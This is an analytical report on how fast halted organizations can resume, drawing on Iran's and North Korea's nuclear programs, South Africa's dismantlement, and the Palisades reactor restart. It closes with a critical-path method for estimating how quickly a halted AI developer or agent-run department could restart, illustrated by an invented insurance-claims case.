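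The two views are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different starting points. Soviet and British designers had to learn most of their skills from scratch. The American estimate concerned a country that had kept people from its earlier program in related work for two decades. Those people might well need only months to finish the remaining work. The estimate would be much less plausible for a country that had the same documents but had lost everyone who wrote them.

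### Killing the scientists

Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020 in an attack near Tehran that Iran blamed on Israel. According to the Arms Control Association, Israel killed at least 14 nuclear scientists during its bombing campaign in June 2025, including some with direct ties to the weapons program before 2003. The dead included Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who spoke at the 2003 meetings, survived an assassination attempt in 2010 and later headed Iran's civilian atomic agency. Another was Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, who appears on the list of SPND officials.

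Israel claimed that the killings in 2025 had helped set the program back and would discourage other scientists from weapons research. Davenport's argument that Iran could not unlearn what it knew suggests they had less effect. Albright later took a middle position, judging that the deaths had made a working bomb much less certain.

Little public evidence exists about the effect of Fakhrizadeh's death. Iran's breakout time kept shrinking afterward, so the killing did not stop enrichment from advancing. But his organization, SPND, did not run the enrichment plants, and no comparable measure exists for the skills of its people.

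US agencies estimated a setback of about six months from the damaged plants, the buried centrifuges and the 2025 killings of scientists combined, so they cannot have thought that the killings alone added much more than half a year. The estimates could still understate the damage, because they cover only how long a successful effort would take. Losing experienced people may have a greater effect on the chance that the effort fails.

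How much the killings matter also depends on whether the victims had trained others. Iran had more than twenty years to train people, and the 2003 plan to move some of the work into universities would have given experienced staff regular contact with students. Fear may have kept some of those students away from military research, as Israel hoped. But the Arms Control Association thought the strikes might make Iran's leaders more eager for a bomb, and a more determined government could offer recruits more money and protection.

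### Staff and records in a restart

Records shorten a restart because people can look up what their predecessors tried, what failed and who was responsible for each part. They cost little to keep and do not age. They are also easy to copy and hide, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that a government has destroyed them all. New staff working only from records would still have to learn the practical skills by trial and error.

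Experienced staff can begin work as soon as someone gives the order, but they are harder to keep than an AI model's weights, which a developer can store on a disk. A government can keep a team's skills only by employing the team or having it train successors. Anyone who was 40 when Iran halted the Amad Plan in 2003 is now 63. Without records, the staff would also have to reconstruct half-forgotten results, and nobody could easily fill in for a colleague who had died.

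Veterans and records are each more useful when an organization has both. Veterans can tell newcomers which reports to trust and supply the steps that seemed too obvious to write down. With the reports, a veteran can also teach work that other people did. This is probably why the Israeli seizure did little to lengthen Iran's resumption time. Israel took perhaps a fifth of the archive, while the rest of the papers and most of the people who understood them remained in Iran. The seizure did more damage by giving foreign governments and inspectors names and places to investigate.

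How much people and records speed a restart also depends on what else the organization has. In 2003 Iran had its full weapons staff and fresh records but almost no working centrifuges, so producing the uranium for a bomb would have taken years however quickly the designers worked. By early June 2025 producing it would have taken only days, and nearly all of the time needed to build a bomb would have gone to the work the old Amad staff knew best. Their skills had probably faded and their records were no better, but Iran's growing uranium stock had made both far more important to how soon it could have a weapon.

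## Freezing, disabling and dismantling: North Korea and South Africa

Iran's 2003 halt left mainly people and documents. When a halted organization also has facilities and material, how quickly it could resume depends on what it does to them. In a freeze, the operator shuts the facilities down but leaves them in working order, so they only need to be switched back on. In disablement, workers damage or remove equipment, and the facilities need repair before they can run. Dismantlement leaves nothing worth repairing, so the owner would have to build again. North Korea froze and later disabled the same nuclear complex, and reversed much of both measures. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and has not rebuilt them.

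### Eight years under seal

North Korea made its plutonium at Yongbyon in three steps. One plant made uranium fuel rods, a small reactor burned them, which turned a little of the uranium into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant separated the plutonium from the spent rods.

North Korea froze all of this under the Agreed Framework, which it signed with the United States on October 21, 1994. It also stopped work on two much larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts compared with the first one's five megawatts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern power reactors and supply fuel oil until they were ready. NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework* lists eventual dismantlement among North Korea's promises, but North Korea did not have to finish this until the new reactors were complete. Their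 completion date kept slipping, and the old plants stood intact under IAEA seals.

About 8,000 spent fuel rods, which North Korea had unloaded from the reactor in 1994, also stayed in the country. Alvarez (2020), who worked on the American effort to secure them, calls that task "the first order of business". Technicians sealed the rods in canisters in a storage pond under IAEA surveillance. American officials expected North Korea to send them abroad eventually, but it never did. The reactor had already produced plutonium in the rods, so they shortened a restart, just as Iran's enriched uranium did.

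*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) traces how the freeze ended. In October 2002 the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program, and fuel oil shipments soon stopped. In December North Korea announced that it was restarting the reactor and ordered the inspectors out. By February 2003 US officials had confirmed that the reactor was running. In early October North Korea said it had reprocessed all the stored rods, and American visitors found the canisters empty the following January. North Korean officials said the reprocessing took less than four months, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

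Lewis's *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* cites David Albright's estimate that the frozen fuel rods yielded 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for three or four bombs at about six kilograms each. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In CISAC's *Hecker responds to NKorea's intent to expand nuclear arsenal*, Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor who had visited Yongbyon several times, says that the device used plutonium, as far as anyone knows. By then North Korea had reprocessed another load of rods, so the device's plutonium may not have come from the frozen fuel, though that fuel had supplied roughly half of the country's stock.

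The freeze did far more lasting harm to the plants that North Korea had not finished or did not maintain. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* estimated that the two larger reactors would have produced 56 and 220 kilograms of plutonium a year, together enough for 55 bombs, compared with one bomb a year from the small reactor. By 2008 Hecker thought neither of the larger reactors could be salvaged. One section of the fuel plant had decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could by then have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons. That figure assumes that North Korea could have finished the larger reactors, but even one of them would have made far more plutonium than the stored rods contained.

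### Taking out the parts

The speed of the 2003 restart led negotiators to look for something harder to undo. In 2007 North Korea was in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, said a sealed plant was already under "political disablement", because North Korea would have to break an agreement with five countries and expel the inspectors before restarting it. He also wanted "actual physical disablement" that would take about a year to reverse.

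Physical disablement could have been brutal. The Arms Control Association's *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* mentions drilling holes in key areas of the plants or filling them with concrete. What the parties agreed on was gentler. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July 2007, and from November its workers cut or removed selected equipment under American supervision. Hecker inspected the results in February 2008, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008) reproduces his report:

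| Plant | Main steps | Time to undo them |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | Remove three dissolving tanks, seven conversion furnaces, the casting furnaces and eight lathes | Close to a year to restore enough of the plant to prepare stored fuel for the reactor |
| Reactor | Cut cooling pipes, strip the inside of the cooling tower, unload 8,000 fuel rods, then remove the control rod drives | A year for the tower, according to the chief engineer, though Hecker thought it could be much quicker |
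| Reprocessing | Cut two of four steam lines, disable the trolley, crane and doors that bring in spent fuel, and remove the drives of the machines that cut it open | Most likely "a matter of months" |

North Korea put all the removed equipment into storage. Hecker thought its leaders had decided to end plutonium production if the other parties kept their commitments, but had "retained a hedge" in case they did not. He estimated that restarting everything would take 6 to 12 months at that point, and 12 to 18 months once North Korea had emptied the reactor and either sold its unused fuel rods or made them unusable.

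Those unused rods were an obvious gap. Bending them would have added several months to a restart, and selling them about a year, but North Korea refused to let anyone spoil them. For safety reasons, workers also left alone the shielded rooms at the heart of the reprocessing plant, which held 80 cubic meters of highly radioactive waste. Hecker warned that North Korea would need to run the plant again within a year or so to deal with that waste.

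The parties also disagreed about maintenance. The United States Institute of Peace's *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* reports that, before the work began, at least one party wanted disablement to include a ban on maintenance. Such a ban costs nothing and becomes more effective with time, as the ruined section of the fuel plant had shown. Yongbyon officials told Hecker in 2008 that seals on the plants prevented maintenance, and that a long enough ban would make a restart impossible.

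In June 2008 North Korea demolished the cooling tower. This was the most visible step, but it did little more to disable the reactor, because workers had already stripped out the tower's interior. The reactor also did not strictly need a tower. Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA safeguards chief, told VOA in 2013 that North Korea could save time by copying the cooling system of a reactor it had allegedly helped Syria build.

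### A year planned, a few weeks needed

North Korea stopped disabling its nuclear facilities in mid-August 2008 because the United States had not yet removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Eight of the eleven disabling steps requested by the United States were complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*, which also reports that US officials expected all eleven to take at least a year to reverse. North Korean specialists then put the equipment back into the reprocessing plant in two to three weeks. They took it out again when the United States removed North Korea from the terrorism list in October.

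The final reversal came in April 2009, when North Korea quit the talks and expelled the monitors after the United Nations condemned its rocket launch. Within two weeks North Korea announced that the reprocessing plant was running. On June 13 it said that it had processed more than a third of its spent fuel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found this plausible, since the plant could handle the whole load of 50 tons in four to six months.

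The one-year figure had the wrong end point because it measured the time to restart the whole complex, including the reactor. North Korea could get more plutonium from the reprocessing plant alone, since it had spent fuel ready to process. Disablement had helped to supply that fuel, because workers had disabled the reactor by moving most of its load into a cooling pool, which is the first step toward reprocessing. Hecker had estimated that the full load contained 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about two bombs.

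Hecker also overestimated how long the reprocessing plant would take to repair. He had allowed months for work that took weeks, even though he had seen the cut pipes and missing motors in person. The parts were in storage nearby, and the people who had removed them knew where they went. While the equipment was back in place during the 2008 dispute, the staff had also carried out maintenance and checked for leaks, which Hecker thought made the 2009 restart easier.

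The reactor, by contrast, stayed off for years, but this does not show that disabling it worked any better. In November 2010 Hecker concluded that North Korea had apparently decided not to make more plutonium for the time being, and could resume all its plutonium work in about six months. When North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, experts again expected this to take about six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. Most of the delay was therefore a matter of choice, which resumption time does not measure. North Korea had meanwhile turned part of the fuel plant into a hall for uranium centrifuges, which gave it another route to a bomb and made the reactor less necessary.

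North Korea had a reason to keep its halt easy to reverse, because it could still bargain with a plant that it was able to restart. Its officials told the American visitors in 2008 that they were "adjusting the speed of disablement" to match the deliveries of aid. They had been promised a million tons of oil and equivalent goods, and had received 200,000 tons of fuel oil. The Senate committee's staff found that the deliveries were late, as the officials had complained.

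### South Africa's secret dismantlement

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) lists one demonstration device, five deliverable weapons and an unfinished seventh device. All used a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each completed device held about 55 kilograms of this uranium, according to NTI.

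The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons. In November 1989 the government decided to stop making them, and on February 26, 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered staff to dismantle all of them. The plant that had enriched the uranium closed the same month. Workers removed the uranium from the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation by September 6, 1991. Ten days later South Africa's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force. The country's first declaration included the uranium but did not mention that it had built bombs. De Klerk revealed the weapons program to parliament only on March 24, 1993.

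South Africa was thorough in destroying its weapons. Workers cut up and melted the sensitive metal parts and detonated the explosive ones. They dismantled the workshop that had cast the uranium and destroyed the software for the weapon-testing equipment. In the week before de Klerk's speech, officials destroyed most of the remaining secret papers. South African History Online puts the total at about 12,000 documents and reports a later explanation that the government wanted to prevent any successor from reconstructing the technology. White minority rule was about to end, and a leader who expects to lose control of an organization has a reason to make a halt hard to reverse by destroying technical records, since a successor could withdraw an order to stop work.

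Other assets survived, including the machine tools that had shaped the bomb parts, which went to ordinary commercial work after decontamination. Many of the staff were still available too, since the IAEA could interview the program's principal personnel in 1993. Kelley found that the former bomb factory was pressing magnets that same year, of the size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He thinks this may have helped the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. If so, skills left over from South Africa's halted program helped programs in other countries.

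The most important surviving asset was the uranium. *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) cites an expert's view that the current stock is largely a surplus from the weapons program. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* gives only a range for the stock, 100 to 1,000 kilograms, and lists no enrichment plants. If 100 kilograms of it is still weapons-grade, that would be enough for one bomb of the old design, or three by the IAEA's standard amount. South Africa's breakout time would then be close to zero, although it has no weapons program and took its bombs apart more than thirty years ago. Building a finished weapon would take longer. South Africa began work on nuclear explosives in 1971 and had its first device, without the uranium, by mid-1977. A second attempt would presumably take less than six years, but it would need a new workshop and new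 drawings.

### Checking an account after the fact

American technicians watched North Korean workers cut pipes, but no inspector saw South Africa dismantle its weapons, so the IAEA had to determine afterward whether the government's account was correct and complete. Completeness was harder to establish because inspectors cannot weigh uranium that a government has hidden.

The IAEA checked South Africa's declaration of highly enriched uranium by accounting for the U-235 at the enrichment plant. The U-235 that enters a plant in natural uranium has to leave in the product, in the waste or as losses, so if South Africa had hidden some of the highly enriched uranium, the declared amounts would add up to less than the input. In 1992, before de Klerk's disclosure, inspectors found apparent discrepancies of this kind. Most of the gap disappeared after they went back through thousands of operating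 records, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to this plant. They also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced while it was running. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that this amount matched the declaration.

The team checked the weapons separately, comparing South Africa's handwritten lists of dismantled parts with the logbooks kept when the weapons were built, and matching the identification numbers on the parts that remained. It audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the civilian corporation and the arms manufacturer, and concluded that all of the uranium had come back. The team also visited sites that South Africa had not listed. An apparent discrepancy at a second enrichment plant, built to make reactor fuel, remained unresolved. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's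 Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that South Africa did not join the countries where the IAEA had found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" until the agency's statement for 2010.

Destroying records had made a restart harder, since new staff would have to recreate the old designs with only the veterans' memories and tacit knowledge. It also made the inspectors' check harder. South Africa had no records of how it had taken apart the demonstration device or the experimental ones. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program either, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. For these, the inspectors could say only that nothing suggested a substantial amount was missing.

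The conflict was less severe than it might have been because the records that would help a restart were mostly different from those that would help inspectors. Inspectors could use an enrichment plant's daily logs to see how much uranium had passed through it, and those logs are of little use to a bomb designer. Weapon drawings show how to build a bomb but not how many were built. South Africa had destroyed most of the design papers and kept the plant logs. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings, photographs and parts that could reveal the design. They asked South Africa to keep the archive records for three months in case of further questions, then destroy them too.

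The IAEA later lost most of its files on the visits. Kelley, the only member of the team cleared to examine the weapon designs, writes that the agency had kept the files locked away and shared them with no government, so there were no copies elsewhere. Some turned up in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them the next year. Much of the detailed knowledge of how the team checked the account now comes from Kelley's memory.

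### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

One test inspectors in South Africa used to decide whether an item had been destroyed was whether restoring it would be faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. They applied the same idea to two deep shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests. In July 1993 workers filled the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete, so that reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. By this standard, dismantlement is complete once the remains of the old plant no longer save any time or money, and North Korea's reprocessing plant was far from that point.

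Cliff and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole countries. They argued that a state with enough money and determination can always rearm, so the dictionary meaning of "irreversible" is no use for disarmament. They proposed a scale based on the cost and difficulty of rearming. A country that has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else is near the low end, and one that has abandoned all its nuclear plants and materials is at the high end. South Africa falls between them because it melted down its bomb cores but kept the uranium.

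Later work added to the scale. A 2018 paper by an international partnership on disarmament verification, described in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), judged irreversibility by the cost, difficulty and time of rebuilding and by the likelihood that others would notice. Ritchie would also count the loss of skills and institutions. There is still no agreed definition, and some experts doubt that looking for one is worth the effort. Mayhew and colleagues also stress that the measures that make rearmament hardest are expensive and require the most intrusive inspections.

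Some critics reject the term "irreversibility." New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that people can rebuild anything they have once built from scratch, and far more easily the second time. On this view, irreversibility has no degrees, so the time and expense of rebuilding, however interesting, have no bearing on it. The objection to the word is fair, but it does not affect the scale, whose proponents also accept that no disarmament is technically irreversible.

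The measures on the scale do not always rise and fall together. North Korea could reverse its freeze quickly but not secretly, because the inspectors had to leave first. In South Africa, anyone who took the uranium out of safeguards would probably be noticed at once, but a few engineers could redraw the old weapon's design in an office without anyone noticing.

Detecting a restart also does little good unless other governments respond. They knew about North Korea's restarts of 2003 and 2009 almost immediately. In 2003 the IAEA's board condemned North Korea and referred the matter to the United Nations, but North Korea went on to separate several bombs' worth of plutonium. Cliff and colleagues argue that inspections can detect rearmament and may deter it, but cannot prevent it without penalties. Both times, the response window was long enough for other governments to see what was happening,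 but they did not find a way to stop it.

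## Licenses, contracts and suppliers: restarting closed power plants

North Korea could restart Yongbyon without anyone's permission, but an American company that wants to reopen a closed nuclear power plant depends on others for a license, a loan, fuel and a contract to sell the electricity. Three companies are now trying to reopen plants. The furthest along is Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor in Michigan that would be the first in the country to restart after a shutdown meant to be permanent.

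### A permanent closure, reversed

Entergy, which then owned Palisades, announced in 2016 that it would close the plant. It first planned to close it by October 2018, then moved the date to May 2022. It also arranged to sell the plant to Holtec, a nuclear company that would decommission it (dismantle it and clean up the site). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, approved the transfer in December 2021.

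The reactor stopped on May 20, 2022. By June 10 workers had moved all its fuel to a storage pool, and three days later Entergy certified to the NRC that the removal was permanent. Under the NRC's rules, this certification ended Entergy's authority to run the reactor or put fuel in it, although the license itself remained in force until March 2031.

Holtec took over the same month and soon said it wanted to restart the plant instead. It had done no major dismantling, but nobody had maintained the equipment for a restart. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a Holtec spokesman acknowledged that the plant had not gone through the standard "layup," the procedure for protecting idle equipment.

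In March 2023 Holtec sent the NRC a proposed path to restarting the Palisades nuclear plant. That September it signed a power sales contract, which Axios (2023) described as needed for the restart, and 16 days later it made its first formal request to the NRC. Two electricity cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, have agreed to buy all of the plant's power for more than 20 years. In the American Nuclear Society's *Will Palisades be the "comeback kid"?*, a Holtec spokesman calls these contracts "essential" because energy prices are volatile.

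The federal government offered Holtec a loan of up to $1.52 billion, Michigan promised grants, and Hoosier received more than $675 million in federal aid toward the cost of the power. Michigan Public reported in 2024 that the loan depended on the NRC's approval. The NRC was in turn reviewing Holtec's finances, and Holtec had to update its application after the loan decision. When agreements depend on each other in this way, an organization that has lost several may be unable to replace them one at a time.

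### Getting the license back

The NRC had no special procedure for reviving a closed reactor. In 2021 it had turned down a petition to write one, saying that owners could apply under the existing rules. Holtec therefore made six requests between September 2023 and May 2024. The NRC's *Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption* (2025) lists them. One asked to withdraw the closure certificates. Others asked to restore the old operating rules and emergency plan, or to transfer the right to operate the plant to a new Holtec company.

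The NRC approved all six requests on July 24, 2025, 22 months after the first was filed, and the change took effect a month later. The agency explained that owners file closure certificates to inform the regulator and the public of their plans, and to set a date after which inspections, fees and safety programs can be reduced. Nothing in the rule's history showed that its prohibitions were "intended to be irreversible," so the closure had been permanent only by the owner's declaration.

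The unexpired license helped a great deal because Holtec could ask for amendments that largely undid the changes made at closure. But Holtec also had to give up the savings that closure had allowed. The NRC canceled six exemptions, including two that had let the plant carry less insurance.

### Repairs that also needed approval

Cracked steam generator tubes, as well as the license, held up the restart of Palisades. In a pressurized-water reactor like this one, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils other water to drive the turbine. Inspectors found cracks in many of these tubes in 2024. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025) counts 1,032 degraded tubes out of 16,438. The committee, which advises the NRC, was concerned that deferred maintenance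 and uncontrolled water chemistry during the idle period had made the cracking worse.

Holtec repaired the tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them, which the plant's license did not yet allow. It asked for permission in February 2025 and had finished the work by September, but the NRC did not approve the repair until October 30. If the NRC had refused, much of that work would have been wasted. Holtec had taken such risks from the start, writing in its December 2023 application that it had begun some restart work "at risk" because approvals, hiring and repairs all took so long. When tasks overlap like this, the resumption time depends on the slowest chain of tasks and can be much shorter than the sum of all the tasks' durations.

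Other repairs had to wait for regulatory approval. In July 2025 Holtec asked the NRC for permission to modify the openings in the reactor's lid through which control rods and instruments pass. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, the agency expected to decide by November 10, but Holtec revised its request in January 2026 and the agency did not approve it until April.

Missing records also caused trouble. In February 2026 Holtec told the NRC that it could not find test reports for the metal used in three welds, according to Michigan Public's *Company can't find documents showing safety of welding at Palisades* (2026). Holtec proposed testing similar metal of the same age from elsewhere in the plant or from other plants. The welds may be sound, but an owner that has lost the proof must recreate it before a regulator will allow a restart.

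Staffing went better. The advisory committee found that many former employees had returned, including experienced operators, and that the plant's training program had regained full accreditation. Holtec (2025) reported that by August 2025 the plant had more than 600 employees, over 1,000 contractors and suppliers, and a full team of licensed operators. The reactor had been closed for only three years, so most of its former staff were still of working age, unlike many veterans of American nuclear testing.

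### Still not generating

In July 2024 an NRC official thought Palisades could restart as early as August 2025. Holtec later expected to supply the grid in October 2025, then in February or March 2026, according to E&E News' *Michigan nuclear plant operator delays restart*. Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Holtec had finished the major repairs but still had more than 5,000 smaller jobs to do and gave no firm date.

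Workers began loading fuel on August 30. In September a fuel assembly, one of the 204 bundles of fuel rods in the core, tilted after the loading machine released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it, but Holtec also needed the NRC's agreement. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported that agreement in mid-October. Later that month the US energy secretary said the plant might restart by the end of November (Carmody and Smith, 2026, *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*).

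The Palisades nuclear plant had not restarted by November 30, when World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that all the fuel was in place and the reactor's lid was back on. Holtec still had to finish other work, test the safety systems, bring the reactor up to temperature and pressure, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

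The item that set the pace changed several times:

| Period | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to September 2023 | Finding a customer and working out a route through the rules |
| September 2023 to August 2025 | The six NRC approvals, with the tube repairs taking almost as long |
| August 2025 to July 2026 | Major repairs and the approvals some of them needed |
| July to August 2026 | Smaller maintenance jobs and tests |
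| August to November 2026 | Loading fuel, including the tilted assembly |

The first row is the least certain, because Holtec was also preparing its applications then. Palisades regained its operating license 29 months after Holtec's letter of March 2023, but more than 44 months after the letter it had still not produced any electricity.

### Two plants with technology companies as customers

The other two restarts began with a large buyer. In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would reopen its Unit 1 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It renamed the reactor the Crane Clean Energy Center. The 1979 accident destroyed the core of the neighboring Unit 2. In October 2025, NextEra announced a restart of Duane Arnold in Iowa, with a 25-year contract to sell power to Google. Google will take most of the output (Stan, 2026, *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane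 Arnold for Google*).

| | Palisades | Crane | Duane Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Main customers | Wolverine and Hoosier | Microsoft | Google |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| License expiry date at closure | 2031 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Planned restart | Originally 2025 | 2027 | Early 2029 |

Both reactors had been closed for about five years when these plans appeared. The physical plants were still there, but now somebody wanted to buy the power for long enough to justify the repairs.

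Crane also needed to regain the right to feed power into the grid. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer rights for 760 megawatts to Crane from another of its plants, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Constellation says the project is ahead of schedule. As of late September, however, it was still seeking an NRC exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Duane Arnold received a state certificate in June but also still needs the NRC's approval. World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) describes inspections and engineering studies still under way.

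Both owners can follow the process Palisades used, which the advisory committee judged could also apply to other closed plants in a similar state. A first restart can therefore shorten later ones, even for organizations that did nothing to preserve their own capacity.

### Why owners pay for idle plants

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) when it pays to keep an idle plant. They treat the plant as an option, which gives its owner the right but not the obligation to restart it. Mothballing the plant costs money at the start and a smaller amount each year for upkeep, and the owner can later pay to reactivate it. Scrapping it ends the upkeep, but getting the plant back then means building a new one.

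If the price of the product moves unpredictably, the best policy depends on four price levels:

*scrap < mothball < reactivate < build new*

An owner should mothball a running plant when the price falls to the second level, and scrap it if the price falls further, to the first. The owner should restart a mothballed plant only when the price rises to the third level, well above the second. Between those two levels the owner should leave the plant as it is, because stopping and restarting both cost money and the price may soon reverse. Two owners of identical plants facing the same price can therefore both be right to keep one running and the other idle.

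Suppose an owner must decide today whether to scrap an unprofitable plant, which is worth nothing as scrap, or keep it idle for two years at $10 million a year. There is a 20 percent chance that demand will recover by then and make a running plant worth $500 million. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Restarting the plant would cost $200 million, and a new one would cost $600 million. Ignoring interest:

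*Value of being able to restart = 0.2 × ($500 million − $200 million) = $60 million*

*Cost of upkeep = 2 × $10 million = $20 million*

The owner should keep the plant, since the option to restart it is worth $40 million more than it costs. The option is valuable because the future value of a running plant is uncertain. On average, that value is only $100 million. If the owner knew it would be exactly that, nobody would spend $200 million to restart the plant, and the owner should scrap it now.

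Scrapping a plant becomes a better choice than mothballing it if upkeep rises above $30 million a year, if the chance of recovery falls below about 7 percent, or if the plant decays so much that restarting it would cost more than $400 million. When upkeep or reactivation is expensive enough, owners skip mothballing and scrap the plant when they stop running it.

American reactors seem close to that last case. An owner who keeps full operating status must keep paying for inspections, security and emergency planning, and the closure certificate allows those costs to shrink. Entergy did not pay to keep Palisades ready, and the neglected steam generators made the restart more expensive. The plant still had some option value because dismantling a reactor is slow, and Holtec changed its mind before it had removed anything essential.

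### The pull of a signed contract

A live license or contract saves the time it would take to get a new one, but only if nothing else takes longer. If Palisades had never lost its authority to operate, Holtec would have avoided a 22-month review but would not have restarted the plant 22 months sooner, because it was not ready for fuel until a year after the review ended. At a well-kept plant with its staff in place, getting the same license might take up nearly all of the resumption time.

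The organization also cannot rebuild agreements alone or in secret, as it could machines and skills. A principal who wants a halt to last can cancel a contract or surrender a license without destroying any equipment, and a restart would then need somebody else's consent. That consent may not be hard to get, as the NRC's decision shows, but the requests were public, so opponents had years of warning. Three environmental groups sued in November 2025 to stop the Palisades restart, though a federal court dismissed the case because only an appeals court could review the NRC's decision.

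Contracts can also push an organization to resume. Holtec has to supply power by March 2027, and it has a large federal loan to repay. The NRC let it use looser limits on working hours for four 60-day periods between August 2025 and June 2026 so that it could finish the restart work, but required it to do more each time to prevent fatigue. Long hours are common during major work on reactors, so they do not prove that the contract determined the schedule. Still, if a principal ordered Holtec to stop now, somebody would have to pay for the broken agreements.

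Contracts create more pressure to restart when they bind the halted organization than when they bind only the other side. The idled chemical company's suppliers have agreed to hold their prices, which makes a restart cheaper but costs the company nothing if it stays closed. If the company had also promised a customer 500 tonnes by March, every week of the halt would bring it closer to a penalty. A contract to pay for something whether or not it is used, such as an AI developer's lease on compute, adds similar pressure because the developer gets nothing for its money until work resumes. A principal who wants to keep the option of restarting without this pressure should therefore keep the agreements that bind only the other side and suspend or renegotiate those that bind the organization.

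## How quickly a halted AI developer or AI-run organization could resume

Cracked tubes, lost permissions and missing paperwork have slowed Holtec's restart of the Palisades nuclear plant. A halted AI developer would restart largely from computer files, which don't wear out like plant equipment, but it would also need machines, people and approval. Estimating how long that would take is a breakout calculation with more factors.

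### From one material to many tasks

Breakout time comes from a single division because one task, enrichment, takes up most of the time. An organization usually has several tasks to finish and can do some of them side by side. Estimating its resumption time takes four steps:

1. Name the end point, and say whose decision starts the clock.
2. List everything the organization needs to reach that point, and the condition each item is in today.
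3. Estimate how long it would take to restore each item from that condition.
4. Work out which tasks have to wait for others, and find the chain that takes longest.

The arithmetic for the last step is:

*Finish of a task = latest finish among the tasks it waits for + its own duration*

*Resumption time = finish of the last task that the end point needs*

Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. Only time saved on that path brings the restart forward, which is why keeping its license would have saved Palisades so little time.

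Some tasks still come down to a division like the one for uranium. If a developer has to finish training a model:

*Training time left = computing work still needed ÷ computing work the available chips can do in a day*

The second number may rise during a halt if the developer keeps adding chips.

An estimate of restart time that uses only average task durations tends to be too low. Suppose a restart depends on two unrelated tasks, each equally likely to take four days or eight. Each takes six days on average, but the restart has to wait for the slower one, which takes eight days in three cases out of four. The average wait is therefore seven days, and it gets closer to eight as the number of such tasks grows.

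### A claims department run by agents

This example uses invented numbers. An insurance company has a department of 300 AI agents that assess and pay claims. The agents run on a model that the company trained itself, using rented computers. The board orders the department to stop and allows it to restart only if a committee of directors approves. Some weeks later, the department's human manager decides to seek a restart. The time to resume runs from that decision to the first payment on a new claim.

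| Input | Condition during the halt | Time to restore | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute contract | In force, with the machines off | 2 hours | Nothing |
| Stored weights | On a backup disk | 1 hour | Machines |
| Code and working records | On a backup disk | 3 hours | Weights |
| Human approval | Committee has to meet | 5 days | Nothing |
| Access credentials | Revoked | 1 day | Approval |

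The access credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agents into the customer files and the payment system. Once everything is in place, the department spends a day on a trial run before it pays anyone.

*Technical chain: 2 hours + 1 hour + 3 hours = 6 hours*

*Permission chain: 5 days + 1 day = 6 days*

*Resumption time: 6 days + 1 day for the trial = 7 days*

The software is ready on the first day and then sits unused for nearly six more, until the security staff issue the credentials. Changing one or two conditions gives these results:

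| What is different | Resumption time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 days |
| The company canceled the compute contract, and a new one takes 4 days | 7 days |
| It deleted the weights, and retraining takes 90 days | About 91 days |
| It did both | About 95 days |
| It deleted the weights, but a free model would serve after 3 days of adaptation | 7 days |
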